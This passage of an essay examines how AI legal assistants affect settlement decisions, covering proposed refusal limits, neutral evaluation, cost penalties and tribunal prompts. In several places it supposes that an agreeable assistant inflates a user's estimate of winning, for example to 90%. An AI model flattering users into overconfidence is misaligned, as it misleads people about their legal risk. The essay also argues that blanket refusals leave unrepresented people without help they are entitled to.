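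The usual objection to such limits is that many people have no lawyer to turn to. Stanford Law School accepts this for the early stages, where a refusal would block the only legal help that some people can readily get. But the objection also applies to the second trigger. About two-thirds of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey had not gone to a solicitor. If an assistant stops helping when a user mentions a deadline, someone with three days left to file a claim and no money for a lawyer may lose the claim. It would be safer for the assistant to keep explaining when, where and how to file, name any free advice services, and hold back only its opinion of the claim.

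The design also conflicts with giving forecasts. By Stanford Law School's own account, an assistant gives legal advice when it says how the law applies to a user's case, and an assistant that forecasts "between 40% and 55%" is doing that. Using the break-even figure may avoid this problem. An assistant can calculate that the engineer needs a 60% chance of winning to justify refusing $45,000, without giving an opinion on his case, and then ask him why he thinks his chances are higher.

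Courts are poorly placed to settle these details. Nippon Life wants an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. Stanford Law School points out that, to grant it, the court would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must refuse and when, and how to measure compliance.

### One evaluation for both sides

All these remedies work on one party at a time, whereas a single evaluation given to both parties directly addresses the gap between their expectations. Some courts offer this as early neutral evaluation, in which an experienced lawyer or judge hears a short version of each side's case and gives a non-binding opinion on the likely result.

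Suppose an assistant has raised the engineer's estimate of his chances to 72%, while the company still puts them at 40%, so there is no settlement range. An evaluator tells both sides that his chances are 50%, and each moves halfway towards that figure. The engineer's estimate is now 61% and the company's is 45%, so they can settle for anything between $46,000 and $60,000.

Even an inaccurate evaluation can have this effect. If the evaluator had said 70%, the gap would have shrunk by the same amount, and the range would have run from $56,000 to $70,000. An error would change the settlement amount but wouldn't prevent a settlement. That is reassuring for a single dispute, but less so if courts used one AI model to evaluate thousands. If the model undervalued a certain kind of claim, those cases would settle for too little, and few would reach a judge who might notice.

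The example also assumes that both sides trust the evaluator equally. Stark and Milyavsky cite research showing that negotiators value a proposal less simply because it came from their opponent, so neither party should choose the evaluator alone. A disappointed party could still ask an agreeable assistant to explain why the evaluator was wrong. However, if the evaluation required both parties to submit their documents, it would also reduce the private information that can cause trials even between perfectly realistic people.

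Results from a related procedure suggest that the benefits of evaluation may be modest. New Jersey required arbitration for car accident claims, and Babcock and colleagues cite studies that found no appreciable effect on settlement rates or legal costs. The arbitrators mostly heard cases that would have settled anyway. Courts could avoid some of this waste by asking each side for a confidential forecast and offering an evaluation only when the forecasts were far apart.

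Babcock and colleagues propose having parties list their weaknesses at the settlement conferences that US federal judges can already order, or before court-run mediation. Neither the opponent nor the judge would see the lists, so the parties would have no reason to write them strategically. Many mediators could do more to prepare the parties. In a survey of over 1,000 mediators cited by Bergen and Kraus, 34% skipped substantive discussions with the parties before the session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases.

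### Court rules and tribunal guidance

Many courts penalise a party who refuses a formal settlement offer and then does no better at trial. This should make people more careful about refusing offers, but it has the least effect on the most confident. Suppose the engineer must pay the company's $15,000 trial costs if he refuses its offer and loses. His expected cost is $6,000 if he thinks he has a 60% chance of winning, but only $1,500 if an assistant has persuaded him that the chance is 90%.

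The rule can even make a settlement harder to reach. With the original forecasts of 60% and 40%, the engineer's minimum falls by $6,000, to $39,000. But the company thinks it has a 60% chance of collecting the penalty, so its maximum falls by $9,000, to $46,000. The settlement range shrinks from $10,000 to $7,000, and about 6 extra percentage points of confidence would now eliminate it, compared with 10 before. However, the added risk also encourages cautious people to settle.

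The Californian records do not show which effect is larger, but a penalty can deter only people who know about it, so an assistant that compares an offer with a trial should include the penalty in the comparison. At a neutral estimate of 50%, the penalty lowers the value of a trial to the engineer from $35,000 to $27,500.

Legal limits on awards may not correct inflated hopes. *Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) models parties who are unaware of their own bias and assume that their opponent sees the case the same way. In the model, a cap on awards changes what each party expects a court to award, and it can increase disputes if the defendant considers it low and the plaintiff considers it high. Assistants might cause a similar problem by quoting the legal maximum to a user who had been expecting much less, so a typical award is a better figure to give.

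Slaw recommends several measures for tribunals but gives no evidence that they work. One is to require parties to disclose when they have used AI to prepare documents or to prepare for a mediation or hearing. This would alert the tribunal to possible invented citations, and it would help researchers, who now have to guess from a document's style whether AI was used. It would do little to correct the user's forecast. A party may also fear that disclosure will reveal their strategy, so a rule should require parties to say only whether they used an assistant and let them keep the conversation private.

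The Slaw column also says tribunals should teach parties to check AI answers and should not assume that parties understand the strengths and weaknesses of their own cases. General lessons about AI's faults may have as little effect as other warnings. The column's most practical suggestion is that tribunals publish ready-made prompts for common disputes. A prompt for dismissal claims could tell the assistant to call the parties "the employee" and "the employer", without saying which one is asking. It could then request each side's best argument, the documents that would settle the disputed facts, and a comparison of the latest offer with going to trial.

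Such a prompt would cost almost nothing, work with whatever assistant people already use, and reach those who never see a lawyer. But users can ignore it, or go back to their old way of asking as soon as an answer disappoints them. A tribunal could measure the prompt's value by sending it to a random half of new parties and comparing how many in each half settle.
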